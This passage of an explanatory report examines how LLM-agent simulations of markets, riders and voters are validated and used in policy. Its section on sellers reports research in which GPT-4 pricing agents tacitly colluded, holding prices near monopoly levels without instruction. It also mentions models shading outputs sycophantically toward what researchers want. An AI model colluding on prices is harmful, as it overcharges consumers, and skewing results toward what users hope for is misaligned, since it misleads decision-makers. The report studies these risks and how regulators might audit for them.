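In both simulated markets, the daily move, v, averages 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1%. Turbulence persists in one market because news arrives in bursts, and in the other because traders react to the previous day's moves. The government then taxes every trade, which makes traders react less. This lowers the 0.9 in the second market to 0.8 and halves its average move to 0.5%, while the average in the news-driven market stays at 1%. Both simulations fit the pre-tax data equally well, so those data cannot show whether the tax would calm the real market.

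*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation that closely fit a whole economy. Simulated and real distributions of household consumption overlapped by 94.9%, and one-year forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8% of actual output. But if an economy grows by 2% or 3% a year, even a forecast of no change would be only 2% or 3% off. Sudden downturns and changes in individuals' working hours were harder to predict, and a government considering a tax needs to know about both.

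Mi and colleagues also had language models choose tax policies. When a model could first test policies in the simulator, simulated GDP during an epidemic was 10.29% higher than when it chose directly. That gain would carry over to a real economy only if the simulator responds to taxes as that economy does.

### Sellers that avoid a price war

When language models themselves set prices, a competition authority wants to know whether they will compete. Fish and colleagues had two agents set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

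Customers in this market choose according to a logit curve, like the bus riders earlier. With a production cost of $1 per unit, the competitive price is about $1.47. At that price, neither firm can earn more by changing its price if the other keeps its price the same, and each earns about $22 per period. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.92 and earn $34 from each. If both firms charge $1.92, either one could cut its price to $1.65 and earn about $41 until the other responds. High prices therefore last only if each firm expects a price cut to lose it more money later than it gains at first.

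Agents using GPT-4 quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Profits came close to the monopoly level when the instructions emphasised profitability. When the instructions pointed out that lower prices usually sell more, profits were lower but still above the competitive level. The researchers then rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agent set higher prices. Agents using GPT-5.2 also set high prices.

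Because the AI agents are themselves the subject of study, the main doubt is whether real markets resemble the simulated one. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found prices 22% above the competitive level when the agents were alike, 10% above it when they differed in patience, and 7% above it when they had unequal access to data. Adding more firms also broke up the collusion. Using models of different sizes did not, because one agent tended to lead and the other to follow.

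Prices can also depend on how a company connects a model to the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high when they saw the full record of rivals' prices and set a new price every period. When agents instead received a summary and chose a spread of prices to draw from over the next 25 periods, they moved towards competitive prices against copies of themselves. The researchers conclude that auditors must look beyond the prompt and the model.

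### Manipulating markets and policing them

A company could use the same experiments to search for pricing rules that keep prices high, and the instructions it chose might look innocent. Traders could rehearse a manipulation on simulated investors before trying it on real ones. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who follow price trends.

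Manipulators can often use a less accurate simulation than a government needs. If a scheme gains $10 million when the simulation is right and loses $1 million when it is wrong, it is profitable on average even if the simulation is right only one time in five. A regulator could not responsibly impose a rule on a whole market based on a simulation that is wrong so often.

Publishing a forecast can also move the market. Suppose the price in Saxena and colleagues' market is 60 and a well-known company publishes a simulation that predicts 90. If four of the six agents adopt that forecast and two stay at 60, the average forecast is 80 and the price rises to 79. The prediction now looks largely right, although the asset is worth no more than before. Anyone who bought before publication can sell at a profit. A forecaster whose publications move prices therefore cannot treat its track record as reliable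 evidence that its simulation is valid.

Competition authorities could use these simulations defensively. An authority with access to a company's pricing agent could place the agent in a simulated market, cut a rival's price and see whether the agent retaliates. The test would have to copy the company's set-up and include several kinds of rivals, since both can change the result. Keppo and colleagues also discuss restricting data sharing between firms and encouraging them to use different algorithms.

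Financial regulators are worried about trading agents too. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that they could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Agencies already use AI to monitor financial exposures and communications in real markets (Davis, 2026, *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*), and simulations could help them decide what to look for.

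*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Zheng, 2026) describes a small pilot simulation that used agents that learn by trial and error instead of language models. Traders who followed the herd produced the most frequent but shortest periods of market stress, while manipulators produced the fewest but longest. If real markets behave the same way, an alarm that only counts stressful periods could miss a manipulator. But the pilot covered only three cryptocurrencies, and ordinary events can also cause long periods of stress. A match with the simulated pattern would be a reason to examine a trader's orders, but not proof of manipulation.

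## Checking predictions about policies that have not been tried

If a simulation predicts that a $2.50 fare would lower a city's ridership by two percentage points, nobody can score that prediction directly, because the city will see its ridership under either that fare or the alternative, but not both. Zhang and colleagues describe such "what if" experiments as the most valuable use of their platform, SocioVerse2, and acknowledge that validating them is inherently difficult.

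Evidence for the prediction must therefore come from elsewhere, such as an earlier fare rise in another city or an experiment on a related question. Its value depends on how similar that case is to the city's own. A robustness audit like the one Ye and colleagues propose cannot provide this evidence.

### Asking whether it looks right

The easiest check is to show the results to someone who knows the subject. A transport planner would notice if simulated residents rode more after a fare increase, but would find it much harder to tell whether a two-point drop in ridership is more realistic than a six-point drop.

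Koaik and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their simulation of pandemic rules in the United Arab Emirates. They took one day in April 2020 and varied the strictness of the rules on a scale from 0 to 100. The share of the simulated population that stayed at home was 73% at a level of 60, 93% at the actual level of 90, and 95% at 100. The simulation passed because stricter rules kept more people at home and the effect levelled off near the top. It would also have passed if the share at level 60 had been 85% or 40%, although a health ministry would draw very different conclusions from those two numbers. Koaik and colleagues say that such results establish plausibility and not causal effects.

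In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies in which LLM agents interact. Subjective judgement was the main form of validation in 22 of the studies and the only form in 15. About half of the 35 included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which they consider an improvement on older agent-based models. One person classified all the studies. The search dates from March 2025, so the counts describe the field's early years.

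The judges in these studies were experts (often the researchers themselves), paid online workers or other language models. Larooij and Törnberg object most to using language models as judges, because they tend to favour their own output. Untrained people are not much better, since they struggle to tell AI-written text from human text. A simulation can therefore look realistic just because the model writes well. Researchers who want to know how a social network's algorithm affects its users, for example, need to check what the agents share and whom they follow. They learn very little about the algorithm's effects by checking whether the simulated posts sound human.

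Larooij and Törnberg propose that, at a minimum, a test should examine the mechanism or outcome the simulation is meant to inform, use evidence from real people, and give a result that holds over several runs. For the bus simulation, this means comparing the simulated response to prices with real riders' responses, rather than judging whether the residents' complaints sound authentic.

### Matching the past

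A backtest runs a simulation on a past period and compares the output with what happened. Koaik and colleagues calibrated their simulation on data up to March 2021 and tested it on dates from October 2021 onwards. They used Google's records of how much activity in six kinds of place had changed from its pre-pandemic level. The simulation's average error was 25.8 percentage points, about 21% lower than the 32.5 points for a standard machine-learning model.

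That improvement comes entirely from workplace activity, where the machine-learning model was off by 70 points and the simulation by 8. Without workplaces, the simulation's average error is 29.4 points and the machine-learning model's is 24.9. A bus operator would care most about public transport, where the simulation was off by 53 points and the machine-learning model by 39. The test also covered only ten personas on ten dates.

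Some backtests use the data they are supposed to predict. Zhang and colleagues simulated car brands' monthly shares of the German market and came within 0.44 percentage points of the official registrations on average. But they had adjusted the simulated shares using those registrations. They acknowledge that this measures how well the simulation reconstructs the past, and that forecasting is a separate question.

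A simulation can also pass a backtest of levels while misestimating the effect of a policy. Suppose that 60% of residents rode before an earlier fare rise and 55% rode after it. In a similar city nearby that kept its old fare, the share fell from 60% to 58% because petrol became cheaper. The fare rise probably lowered the first city's share by about three points, and cheaper petrol lowered it by the other two. A simulation that attributed all five points to the fare would match the city's records but overstate the effect of the next rise.

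The comparison with the nearby city is a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control expose some people to a policy and leave similar people unexposed. It is a much better test than the raw record because it estimates the treatment effect. It still assumes that the two cities would have changed in the same way without the policy. Koaik and colleagues call the pandemic a global natural experiment, but their test covers one country and has no comparison group. People may have stayed at home because of the rules or because they feared infection, so matching the total doesn't show that the agents responded correctly to the rules.

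### When a backtest measures memory

A language model's training data may include reports of the past events used in a backtest, a problem called leakage. Suppose a modeller tests a simulation on ten past fare rises, and the training data includes news reports about six of them. If the predictions are off by one point for those six and five points for the other four, the average error is 2.6 points. The modeller should expect an error of five points for a fare rise that has not happened.

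Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) argue in *Large Language Models* that a test of this kind is valid only if its cases are no more likely to appear in the training data than the cases the researcher wants to predict, or if the overlap makes no difference to the model's error. They compare this overlap, known as leakage, to omitted variable bias, the distortion that arises when a study leaves out a factor linked to both cause and outcome. The training data cannot contain the result of a policy that nobody has tried, so a test full of well-documented policies will usually make the simulation look too accurate.

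Ludwig and colleagues tested for leakage by taking descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016 and giving GPT-4o the first half of each description. The model completed 344 of them word for word, and still completed 330 when told to ignore anything after the bill's introduction. In a test with 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, exact completions rose from 60 to 73 when the model was given the same instruction.

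These completions are better evidence of leakage than the model's forecasts in the same study. GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House in 91.2% of cases, but only 7.4% of the bills passed, so always answering "no" would have been right 92.6% of the time. Earlier research that Ludwig and colleagues cite found a clearer case of leakage. When researchers asked Llama 2, a model from Meta, to predict companies' risks from earnings calls held in late 2019, its answers mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases.

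The completion test can reveal leakage but cannot rule it out, because a model may have learned from a document without being able to reproduce it. The pandemic backtest is vulnerable to such undetected leakage because Google released the model it used, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, years after the test period, and each prompt stated the date. Fourteen of the studies in Larooij and Törnberg's review relied mainly on reproducing well-known social patterns, such as echo chambers, which a model may also have learned from social-science literature in its training data.

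Ludwig and colleagues recommend designing the test so that leakage cannot occur. A researcher can use a model with published, fixed weights and test it only on events that happened after the weights were published, or use confidential records that have never been public. Commercial models are harder to test because their owners don't disclose the training data and may keep updating the model. Even a test without leakage becomes less useful over time because its results may enter the training data of the next model.

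Zhang and colleagues ran one fairly long test on events after the language model's stated knowledge cutoff. They simulated 300 American manufacturers answering the monthly survey behind the purchasing managers' index, a widely watched measure of factory activity, and scored the 32 months after the cutoff. The average error was 0.892 index points, compared with 0.894 for repeating the previous month's figure. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 58.6% of the time, against 51.7% for a stand-in for market forecasts. Those percentages are consistent with 17 and 15 correct predictions out of 29, which would be a difference of two months. Their simulation of consumer confidence beat twelve statistical models over 75 months, but the only test after the cutoff covered three additional months.

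The factory test shows that the simulation wasn't merely reproducing memorized answers. However, it only tests forecasts of an index from one month to the next, and a simulation can make those forecasts well without being able to predict how firms would respond to a new tariff.

### Experiments the model has not seen

Withheld experiments are a better test of a policy simulation because an experiment measures the effect of a change. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues the largest such test of its time. The study covered 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative US samples, along with an archive of replications. The effects GPT-4 predicted correlated at 0.91 with the real ones, after an adjustment for measurement error. Ordinary people who made the same predictions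 reached 0.84. Experts, where their forecasts were available, did about as well as GPT-4.

The 0.91 is a correlation, so GPT-4 predicted about 83% of the variation, which is still impressive but not the 91% that Anthis and colleagues describe. They also point out that Hewitt's team did not report how the model did on the experiments that people found hard to predict. Those results matter because a city has little use for a simulation that only confirms what its planners would have guessed.

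Simulated results can correlate highly with human results and still include many false positives. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study by Cui and co-workers that used language models to repeat 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, with the right direction and statistical significance. But they produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human study had found none.

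Suppose a government simulates 100 policies, of which 20 would work. At those rates, the simulation reports an effect for 16 of the 20 that work and for 66 of the 80 that don't. Of those 82 policies, about 20% work, the same share as in the original 100. This calculation is pessimistic because it uses the highest rates found, 81% and 83%, which may come from different models. A human study can also miss a real effect. Still, the calculation shows why a success rate on known effects means little until the researchers also report how often the simulation finds an effect where there should be none.

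Small effects are the hardest to predict. In four simulated social situations that Hullman and colleagues describe, the model predicted the correct direction for 10 of 12 causal links, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller effects. Many policy changes also have small effects. City officials considering a new timetable, for example, may most need to know whether it will gain or lose riders when the effect is close to zero.

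Researchers can extend a test to policies nobody has tried if they define those policies in advance, an approach Hullman and colleagues attribute to Manning and Horton. A city might list five bus fares, four timetables and three kinds of discount, which gives 60 combinations. It could draw 12 of them at random, run survey experiments with real residents on those, and compare the results with the simulation. Because the city chose the 12 at random, the average error on them is an unbiased estimate of the average error on all 60, even if the model has memorised some cases. The city can also calculate how uncertain that estimate is. However, the estimate applies only to the 60 combinations, so it would not cover a fare left off the list, such as free travel.

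### Forecasts made in advance

A modeller who publishes a forecast before the event cannot adjust the simulation to fit the result. In 2025, Anthis and colleagues wrote that they had not seen anyone preregister a simulation's predictions, and urged researchers to do so alongside forecasts from human experts. Verasight has since come close to this by freezing its forecasts for the 2026 Senate races.

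Unlike an election forecast, a policy forecast compares two possible futures. Suppose a city considering a fare increase registers a prediction that 30% of residents will ride at the old fare and 28% at the new one. If it then raises the fare everywhere and counts 27%, the second prediction was off by one percentage point. But nobody can observe how many residents would have ridden at the old fare, so nobody can check the first prediction or the predicted two-point drop.

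The city could learn much more by raising the fare in stages. If it raised the fare immediately on a randomly chosen half of its routes and six months later on the rest, it could check the predictions for ridership both with and without the increase. Suppose that ridership, measured on the same basis as the forecast, was 27% on the routes with the new fare and 31% on the others. Each prediction would be off by only one point, but the increase would have reduced ridership by four points, twice the predicted loss. Riders who switched from the more expensive routes to the cheaper ones would make the loss look larger than it is.

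A single correct prediction would prove little about a simulation's accuracy. If the simulation predicts only whether a fare change will raise or lower ridership, it will be right half the time by luck. A forecasting record becomes informative after dozens of policies, and cities don't change their fares that often, so several cities would probably have to pool their forecasts and results.

### Are these problems tractable?

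Anthis and colleagues think critics have been too pessimistic. They sort the difficulties into five challenges, which they call tractable. Simulated people are too alike (diversity), simulations of some groups are systematically wrong (bias), and outputs are skewed towards what the user seems to want to hear (sycophancy). A model may also produce human-looking results by methods no human uses (alienness), or fail in settings unlike those in the existing research (generalisation). For each challenge they list remedies, such as adding long interviews to the prompts, training models on data from human experiments, and prompting a model to predict as an expert instead of playing a part.

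The best argument for these simulations is how quickly they have improved. In Hewitt's study, predictions from two versions of GPT-3 had correlations of −0.09 and 0.25 with the real effects, while those from GPT-3.5 reached 0.82 and those from GPT-4 reached 0.91. Most simulations had used only a few of the available remedies, so there was room for more progress.

Sycophancy is a particular concern in policy work. Anthis and colleagues suggest that if a model can infer what the researchers hope to find, its results may shift in that direction. If the prompt mentions that the transport authority wants to raise fares, the simulated riders might accept the rise too easily. A city could test for this by rerunning the simulation with a prompt that names a sponsor who opposes the rise.

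Even so, Anthis and colleagues recommend current simulations only for pilot and exploratory studies. They rank large-scale policy experiments among the most difficult applications, because researchers could not run the same experiments with human subjects. They suggest testing the parts of such a simulation separately, for example how individual riders respond to a price. But parts that pass their tests can still produce the wrong result when they interact, as in the example of friends meeting at the bus stop.

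Hullman and colleagues are stricter, arguing that however closely a simulation matches reality in tested cases, this cannot guarantee that it is unbiased in a new one. Even small errors matter if they are correlated with what is being studied. In one demonstration they cite, a language model labelled data with 90% accuracy, yet the resulting estimate was off by about 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained it only about 40% of the time.

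A simulation cannot guarantee the effects of an untried policy, but a city council rarely has such a guarantee from any source, and its alternative may be a consultant's guess. If a simulator had correctly forecast the effects of forty fare changes in other cities, the council would have good reason to take its next forecast seriously, even without proof that the simulator's errors cancel out. The survey experiments in Hewitt's study begin to build such a record for people's answers to questions. Better models alone cannot provide one for fares, because someone also has to collect the outcomes of actual fare changes.

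### Correcting a simulation with real answers

If a city can survey some real people, it can measure the simulation's error and subtract it. This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) traces its logic to older techniques of survey statistics.

In a hypothetical example, a city simulates 10,000 residents, and 62% of them support a $2.50 fare. The city also asks 400 randomly chosen real residents whether they support it. It then simulates a twin of each of these people, using the same kinds of personal details as in the first simulation, and asks the twins the same question. Among the real residents, 51% support the fare, compared with 60% of their twins.

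| | Person supports | Person opposes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin supports | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Twin opposes | 24 | 136 | 160 |
| Total | 204 | 196 | 400 |

The model overstates support among these 400 people by nine points. Subtracting that from the large simulation gives the corrected estimate:

62 + (51 − 60) = 53%

The same calculation can start from the survey of the 400 real people. Their simulated twins are two points less favourable than the simulated population as a whole, which suggests that the sample happens to include slightly too many likely opponents. Adding two points to the survey result to correct for this also gives 53%.

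In general, if f is the model's prediction and Y is a person's real answer,

corrected estimate = average of f over all agents + average of (Y − f) over the real people

The model's bias appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels on average, however large it is. What remains is chance. For the survey alone, the standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is √(0.25 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. For the corrected estimate, the survey has to measure only the gap between person and twin. That gap is −1, 0 or 1, and it differs from 0 for 84 of the 400 people, or 21%. Its variance is 0.21 − 0.09² = 0.202. The variance of the agents' answers is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236, so

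standard error = √(0.236 / 10,000 + 0.202 / 400) = 0.023

or 2.3 points. A survey without any simulation would need about 470 people to be this precise, so the 10,000 agents were worth about 70 interviews.

If people and twins disagreed 30% of the time instead of 21%, with the same averages, the standard error would be 2.7 points, which is larger than the error from the survey alone. Newer versions of the method avoid this by giving the correction a weight, λ, between 0 (use only the survey) and 1 (the calculation above). Hullman and colleagues explain that a well-chosen λ makes the estimate at least as precise as the survey alone, given large enough samples. With the example's original 21% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.58, and the estimate becomes 52% with a standard error of 2.0 points, as if the city had surveyed roughly 600 people.

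Real digital twins are unlikely to help this much. In the table, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers is 0.59, about three times the average that Peng and colleagues found in their large test of digital twins. For a well-scaled prediction, Wei and Zhu approximate the effective number of people as n / (1 − R²), where n is the number of people interviewed and R² is the share of variation that the model predicts. With a correlation of 0.2, R² is 0.04 and the 400 people count as about 416, so the city could get the same benefit by interviewing 16 more residents.

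Tests on real data have found similarly modest gains. Wei and Zhu applied the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys, using about three million census-style records to represent the population. On average, the best language-model predictions helped as much as enlarging the surveys by less than 3%. The equivalent gain from conventional models trained on earlier answers was 7% to 12%. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was at most as useful as having 11,275 human decisions. They also describe another study with gains of up to 14%.

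Language models have an advantage on new questions because a conventional model needs past answers to learn from. Wei and Zhu found that GPT-5-mini predicted self-rated health about as well as a conventional model trained on roughly 1,000 people. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, a paper from April 2026, uses earlier pairs of human and simulated answers to estimate which new questions will have simulated answers that are hardest to correct. A survey company could then decide how many people to ask about each question without running a pilot.

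The number of people needed to make a correction safe varies. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) lists the factors it depends on, including the response rate, how much answers differ and which subgroup the client cares about. For example, a citywide sample of 400 people may include only six wheelchair users, so a correction for wheelchair users would rest on those six.

### No answers to correct with

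The nine-point correction applies to only one question. Suppose the council now considers a different plan, a $2.50 fare with free travel for low-income riders, and 70% of the agents support it. Applying the old correction gives 61%. But the model may overestimate how favorably people react to free travel for others. If it overstates support for this plan by 20 points, true support is 50% and the council has no majority. The city cannot learn the size of this error from answers about the first plan.

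The city can check predicted opinions by surveying another 400 residents, because people can have a view of a policy before it exists. Predicted behaviour is harder to check. Residents can say whether they would still ride the bus at $2.50, and the city can correct the simulation to match their answers, but this improves only its estimate of what people say they will do. Some who say they will buy a car won't, and others will gradually stop riding without having planned to.

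The city needs data from people who have faced the new fare to correct a prediction of behaviour. It could try the fare on a few routes and record whether 400 riders there keep using the bus, along with 400 on other routes. The standard error of the difference between the two groups would be about 3.5 percentage points using the riders alone, and about 3.3 using the simple correction with twins as good as those in the table. In either case, the city could not reliably distinguish a five-point loss from no loss. The simulation would make the trial slightly more informative, but the evidence about the fare would come from the trial, which already involves trying the policy on some riders.

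Ludwig and colleagues reach the same conclusion about simulated subjects in general. They argue that simulated subjects can amplify a sample of real people but cannot fully replace it. They also say that without human answers, researchers cannot tell the size or direction of the model's errors. When Ludwig and colleagues used language models to label texts about finance and politics, changing the model or the wording of the prompt changed the size of the estimated effects and sometimes reversed their direction.

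Predictions about a policy that affects a whole economy at once are even harder to check. If a country replaces its income tax, no group stays under the old tax for comparison, and a small trial would miss the changes in wages and prices that follow when everyone pays the new one.

### When the human answers are wrong

All these checks use human data as the ground truth. Larooij and Törnberg note that online workers who make judgments or answer questions for researchers may be using language models themselves, and Wei and Zhu cite warnings that AI-generated answers threaten the integrity of surveys.

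Such answers can make a simulation look better than it is. Suppose a language model wrote 40 of the 400 residents' answers in the earlier example. If 60% of those 40 answers are in favour, as with the twins, and 50% of the 360 real people are in favour, the survey still shows 51%. The measured gap between people and twins is nine points, but the gap for real people is ten, so the corrected estimate is 53% when it should be 52%. With more AI-written answers, the measured gap would shrink further, and the city would conclude that its simulation had improved.

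Careless or bogus answers can have the opposite effect. If 2% of residents use the night bus and 5% of respondents tick "yes" or "no" at random, the survey will show about 4.4% using it. A simulation that correctly put the figure at 2% would appear to miss more than half of the night riders, and the correction would make it less accurate.

Published experiments are an imperfect standard too. Hullman and colleagues point out that many well-known findings in the behavioural sciences have failed to replicate, often because the original samples were small. Few of the validation studies they examined took this into account. The result of a single experiment on 80 students may be wrong, so whether a simulation matches it does not settle whether the simulation is accurate.

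The bus operator can check its figures more easily than most organizations because its ticket machines record who paid, without a survey. It could compare the night-bus figure with a month of ticket sales before using the survey to correct anything. A ministry that wants to know whether people trust a new benefits system has no equivalent record.

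## How simulated results come to be treated as evidence

A ministry that cannot check a simulation may still find it useful, depending on what officials take the output to show. A simulated rider's complaint about the last bus can prompt a planner to recheck the timetable, and it hardly matters whether the complaint is typical. But if the planner reports that 62% of residents support the new fare, the simulation has to reflect residents' views accurately.

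### Questions for a focus group

GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, uses simulated citizens to raise questions about draft announcements. *Before It Goes Public*, which it published in September 2026, describes Echo, an app that shows an officer how a set of personas might react to a draft. The agency built the personas on transcripts of real focus groups, so that their objections trace back to things Singaporeans have said. Echo also reviews pictures. As an example of the kind of mistake it hopes to catch, GovTech cites a British stay-at-home poster from January 2021 that showed women cleaning, teaching and looking after children while the only man relaxed on a sofa. The British government withdrew the poster within days.

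The team tried Echo on a sample Budget announcement of another $2 billion over three years to help employers raise the pay of workers earning up to $3,000 a month. A small-business owner persona objected to the cost, the regulation and the effect on staffing. A "critical intellectual" persona asked what would change once the three years of support ended. Clearer wording might satisfy the owner, but the intellectual's question is about the policy itself. An officer can judge the merits of both objections without knowing how many Singaporeans share them.

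GovTech describes this output as "hypotheses, not conclusions" and warns that treating it as public opinion misuses the tool. Focus groups can take months to organise and analyse, but the agency wants officers to bring sharper questions to them, not hold fewer of them.

Relying on Echo is riskier when the personas raise no objection. Personas built on old transcripts tend to repeat objections to old policies, and language models often leave out unusual reactions, so a draft that draws no complaints may still offend people. If agencies held fewer focus groups, they would have fewer new transcripts, and the personas would gradually go out of date.

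### Thirteen thousand agents in a stadium

At Carnegie Mellon University, a simulation helped change official procedures. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with five university officials responsible for emergencies and crisis communication. The first prototype had 100 agents react online to a lockdown announcement. The officials doubted its value because they could not compare the agents' reactions with real conversations, many of which take place in private channels. The team then switched to the graduation ceremony, held every year in a stadium where they could watch the crowd leave.

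The final version had about 13,000 agents, one for each person at the real event. GPT-4.1 chose each agent's destination and wrote its messages to friends and relatives, while hand-written rules handled walking and collisions. The officials judged that the simulated crowd left an ordinary ceremony much as the real one did. That made them willing to simulate storms and bomb threats, even though they had no way to check those results. The researchers call this a "trust bootstrap".

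In the simulated storm, opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut the time needed to evacuate 80% of the agents by 23.0%. Moving the volunteers who direct the crowd made little difference. The university sent the exit proposal to a feasibility review. It immediately adopted proposals to train the volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones during a localised threat, and to use different procedures for different emergencies. An official could defend these two proposals without claiming that the simulation predicts evacuation times.

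A weakness of the trust bootstrap is that the way people walk out after a ceremony shows little about how they would move if they feared a bomb. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed a crowd under threat and did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

The order of events also shows how early a simulation can enter official practice. The officials trained volunteers with recordings of a 3,000-agent version before the May 2025 ceremony and documented this in the after-action report, which guides later planning. At the ceremony, the researchers saw the worst congestion near the family seats, where students went to find their relatives. The version used in training had no family members, although they and other guests made up more than half of the real crowd. The team found this omission within weeks because it could watch the real event, and few policies can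 be checked that soon.

### Simulated focus groups in political parties

In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) set out when a political party may replace a focus group with simulated voters, which depends mainly on the party's purpose. A party that wants to learn how voters form their views on an issue, by listening to them argue, needs a human group even when the stakes are low. Language models tend to agree with each other, drift out of character and drop minority views, so a simulated discussion may lack the disagreements the party wants to observe.

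A party that only wants to compare messages it has already written may use a simulation, with conditions that become stricter as mistakes become more costly:

| What the party does with the result | What the simulation needs |
|---|---|
| Learns from it internally | Personas invented by a language model are enough |
| Makes limited, reversible decisions, such as scheduling | Simulated voters built from real data, with a round of human answers to correct them where needed |
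| Buys advertising or targets voters | Correction with human answers, plus a test on real people before the party acts |

The paper illustrates these rules with an invented campaign that has three messages. Simulated voters engage most with message A, but real voters respond most strongly to message B and doubt message A for reasons the simulation missed. The campaign then uses simulated groups to rehearse attacks on message B and returns to real voters before buying advertisements. In the podcast *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Novelli gives joining a political alliance as an example of a decision too risky to base on a simulated group.

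The table may be wrong to treat personas built from real data as safer than invented ones. In the large test of digital twins by Peng and colleagues, 500 answers about each person did not improve estimates of the average answer, so the extra data may increase a party's confidence more than its accuracy. People can also use a result for a riskier purpose than its maker intended. For example, a junior employee may simulate three slogans as an internal exercise, and a campaign director may then put the winner in an advertising plan.

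Novelli and colleagues use the term "automation drift" for the gradual shift towards treating a quick optimisation as final evidence. They also expect parties that rely on simulations to lose their skill at interpreting real voters, including the ability to tell polite agreement from enthusiasm. Those parties would then find it harder to notice when a simulation is wrong.

### Other uses in government

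Little public information is available about government use of these simulations. In December 2025, eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* reported that public institutions were increasingly using AI to anticipate reactions to their decisions. DataDiggers' *Simulating Policy Reaction Using Correlix Models*, a seller's account of its own product, describes an unnamed Central European government agency that ran 12 policy simulations and refined its proposals. The agency's representative says the results matched the agency's real polling better than expected, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing which agency and polls were involved.

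*It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) cites a 2025 report in The Spectator that Morgan McSweeney, then the British prime minister's chief of staff, was experimenting with synthetic voters. It is unclear whether these experiments influenced any decision. Jon Nash, whose company builds simulated respondents for campaigns, told Key that policymakers have "very little appetite for anything synthetic" because it lacks credibility. This reluctance probably limits official use, but it also gives anyone who does use a simulation a reason not to say in the final document that the results were simulated.

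### From a test run to an official figure

The policy record consists of the memos, impact assessments and other official documents on which a public decision is formally based. Luo and colleagues warn that a simulation can gain authority by entering this record, even if everyone involved first regarded it as provisional, and that later modellers may then use it as a baseline. Luo and colleagues give no example of this whole process happening with LLM agents.

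Suppose an analyst tests a $2.50 bus fare with three language models, which predict that the share of residents who ride will fall by 1, 2 and 6 percentage points. The analyst stresses in the notes that the models disagree, but the director's summary has room for only one figure, so the analyst gives the middle one. The 2-point drop then appears in the budget paper as what the city expects, without the names of the models, the wording of the personas or the 6-point prediction.

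A year later, a consultant cites the budget paper as the city's own estimate, and a neighbouring city cites the consultant. A university team then builds a new simulation and calibrates it until it reproduces the two-point loss. Anyone who looks up the question now finds four documents that agree. All four depend on the same run, so if its estimate has a typical error of 3 points, their average does too. Averaging four independent estimates, each with that typical error, would reduce it to 3 / √4, or 1.5 points.

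The calibration can also spread the mistake to new questions. Suppose the true loss is 5 points and the university's agents originally predicted this correctly. To match the official figure of 2 points, the team multiplies the agents' response by 0.4. If the agents correctly predict a 10-point loss at a $3.00 fare, calibration lowers the forecast to 4 points. The calibrated forecast is then off by 6 points, twice the error in the official figure.

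Luo and colleagues are most worried about groups that have suffered discrimination, because the historical data used for validation may be a product of discriminatory policy. For example, if a poor district has only one bus an hour, few residents will ride it. A simulation calibrated to those ridership figures may represent residents as having little interest in buses and predict that cutting the service would do little harm. If the city then cuts the service, ridership falls further, and the new data seems to confirm that residents have little interest in buses.

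Fake election polls in 2026 show how easily a poll result can spread with little information about how it was produced. The Associated Press reported that Median Strategies, a previously unknown organisation, invented polls in at least three states. According to NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a ‘Social Experiment’*, the Los Angeles poll included only one sentence on its methods. Mayor Karen Bass cited the poll in a post, which she later deleted, as evidence that her campaign was gaining momentum. Median's Wisconsin poll gave one candidate for governor a 23-point lead in a primary that her rival won by half a point, according to Rothschild (2026) in *Synthetic everything is warping America*.

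Another firm, Wedgewood Polls, got its invented numbers into several major polling averages. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) found that the numbers also appeared in AI platforms' answers about 15 races. If a simulated voter's language model searches the web, it could easily pick up the same numbers, and the simulation would then appear to confirm them.

Both firms fabricated these polls and admitted it within months. AAPOR (2026), the American pollsters' association, said Median's responses were "simply made up". The polls show only how a number can spread after publication, whatever its origin. Journalists and rival analysts check election polls, and an election soon provides a result for comparison. An estimate in a city's budget paper usually has no such outside scrutiny and no later result to compare it with.

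### Significant results about the model

A low p-value can make a simulated result look well tested. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if chance alone were responsible. Suppose 60% of agents ride at the old fare and 58% at the new one. With 500 agents at each fare, the p-value is about 0.52, so the difference could easily be chance. With 10,000 at each fare, it is about 0.004, and most researchers would call the result significant. But the 19,000 additional answers come from the same model, so they add no information about real riders.

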